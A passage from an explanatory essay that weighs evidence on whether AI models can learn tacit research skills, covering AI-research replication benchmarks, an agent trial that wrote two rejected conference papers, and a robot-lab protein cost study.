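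The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the answers showed that the models already had the relevant knowledge but had not recognized that it applied. The centrifuge engineers similarly struggled to tell which figures on a drawing mattered, and more documents would not have solved either problem. However, the test is small, and each model tried each task only once. A model also lost marks for choosing a different experiment from the laboratory's, even though its choice might have been just as good.

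Trained scientists also seem to find AI less useful at the bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### Reproducing AI research

AI systems can attempt AI research, because nearly all of it happens on a computer. An AI agent is a model that can use software and work through many steps without a person approving each one. If papers contain everything a reader needs to reproduce their results, a competent agent should be able to do so.

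In 2025, AI agents mostly could not replicate machine learning research from written papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 20 papers from a leading conference, giving them no code to start from. It divided the work into 8,316 separately graded parts, drawn up with the papers' authors. The best agent scored 21.0 per cent. Researchers with doctorates in machine learning tried some of the same papers and did better.

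*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) sets a task that looks easier. It draws on a competition in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible and publish each new record. In each of 19 cases, AI agents received the code behind the previous record and had to reproduce the next improvement. They struggled even when the researchers described in detail what to change.

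These results are now out of date, although the later evidence comes from different tests. CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that agents succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. CORE-Bench is easier than PaperBench because the code already exists, so these scores do not show how well today's agents would do with the paper alone. The company Prime Intellect reports that agents it ran in 2026 beat the human baseline in the contest to train a small model quickly.

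Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic reported these results on its own models and warns that they do not mean real training runs have become 52 times faster. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started with the same code. It shows a large improvement at a task where the goal is fixed and a computer can check every attempt.

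### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no such score. They gave the agents the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, rented chips, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

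The agents did all the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had tried first, but dropped them after small tests on poorly chosen data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction after that, although it had 110 hours left. Both asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and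 narrowing their claims.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the same problems appeared. This agent found more realistic data, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before settling on an approach.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team disclose, as a possible bias, that they already doubted AI would soon improve itself out of control. Stronger models have come out since. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so the trial does not show how far the agents were behind a person with equal time.

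A conference rejection is also weak evidence by itself. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. But bad luck is an unlikely explanation here, because these reviewers had spent months on the same questions, gave detailed reasons and scored the papers near the bottom of the scale.

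In an experiment that Anthropic describes, agents did much better at an open problem that came with a score, which was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

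AI models' research judgement may also be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the work, judged the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64 per cent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

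### Copied skill or a better library

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, asks whether AI lowers the barrier of tacit knowledge or only makes explicit knowledge easier to use. If AI can learn a skill that nobody has written down, a developer needs to teach it to only one model, and anyone with that model's weights can copy the skill. But users will still have to practise if AI supplies only what people have already written.

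The case for copying starts with how developers train models. Besides giving models text to read, developers have them attempt problems that a computer can check, then reinforce whatever worked. A model can pick up useful habits this way that no document describes, much as an apprentice does. The agents' skill at repairing broken software fits this explanation, since engineers learn much of that skill on the job. The training-code result fits it too, although programmers have published many ways to speed up such code. Unless someone can show which methods appeared in the model's training text, no one can tell from that result whether the model learned the skill through practice or made very good use of published methods.

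The case for the library is that AI has helped least where documents give the least guidance, such as in choosing the next experiment or deciding to abandon an approach. But the biology trial supports this less than it first seems to. The models made serious mistakes on the computer-based part, where written knowledge should have been enough, while more than half of the people working without AI learned to grow cells. LabBench is also an imperfect fit, because its models had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

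On this evidence, AI can probably turn some tacit skill into a copyable file when a computer can check the work. The evidence for manual skills is much weaker, partly because developers can't easily give a model practice at them. A developer can let a model attempt a programming problem millions of times, but giving it the same practice in a laboratory would require millions of real experiments.

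Fast feedback also helps whoever uses the finished model. An agent that tests a change to a program every ten minutes gets through 200 failures in about 33 hours, while the centrifuge team in the earlier illustration would take nearly four years. The computer usually records what went wrong in text the agent can read, and a failed attempt destroys nothing. Laboratory cells take days to grow, and they may die for a reason nobody noticed or measured.

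Not all software work has this advantage. Large training runs are too expensive for developers to fail at them often. The agents that wrote the rejected papers got quick results from each experiment, but they had no quick, reliable way to tell whether the project was worth continuing. The important difference is therefore whether people can measure success cheaply and often, which is sometimes possible in physical work too.

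Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes how OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model helped design more than 36,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost of making a test protein from $698 to $422 a gram. People chose the goal and set the limits. The largest improvement came when the team gave the model internet access and analysis tools and improved some of the ingredients at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the saving was due to the model. The problem was unusually well suited to automation because the robots could repeat one kind of experiment with different mixtures and compare the results by cost.

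Centrifuge builders, too, can get some feedback faster with instruments such as the balancing machine at Rashdiya. But these instruments can't show whether a bearing will last for years or whether operators can keep a cascade running when one of its machines crashes.
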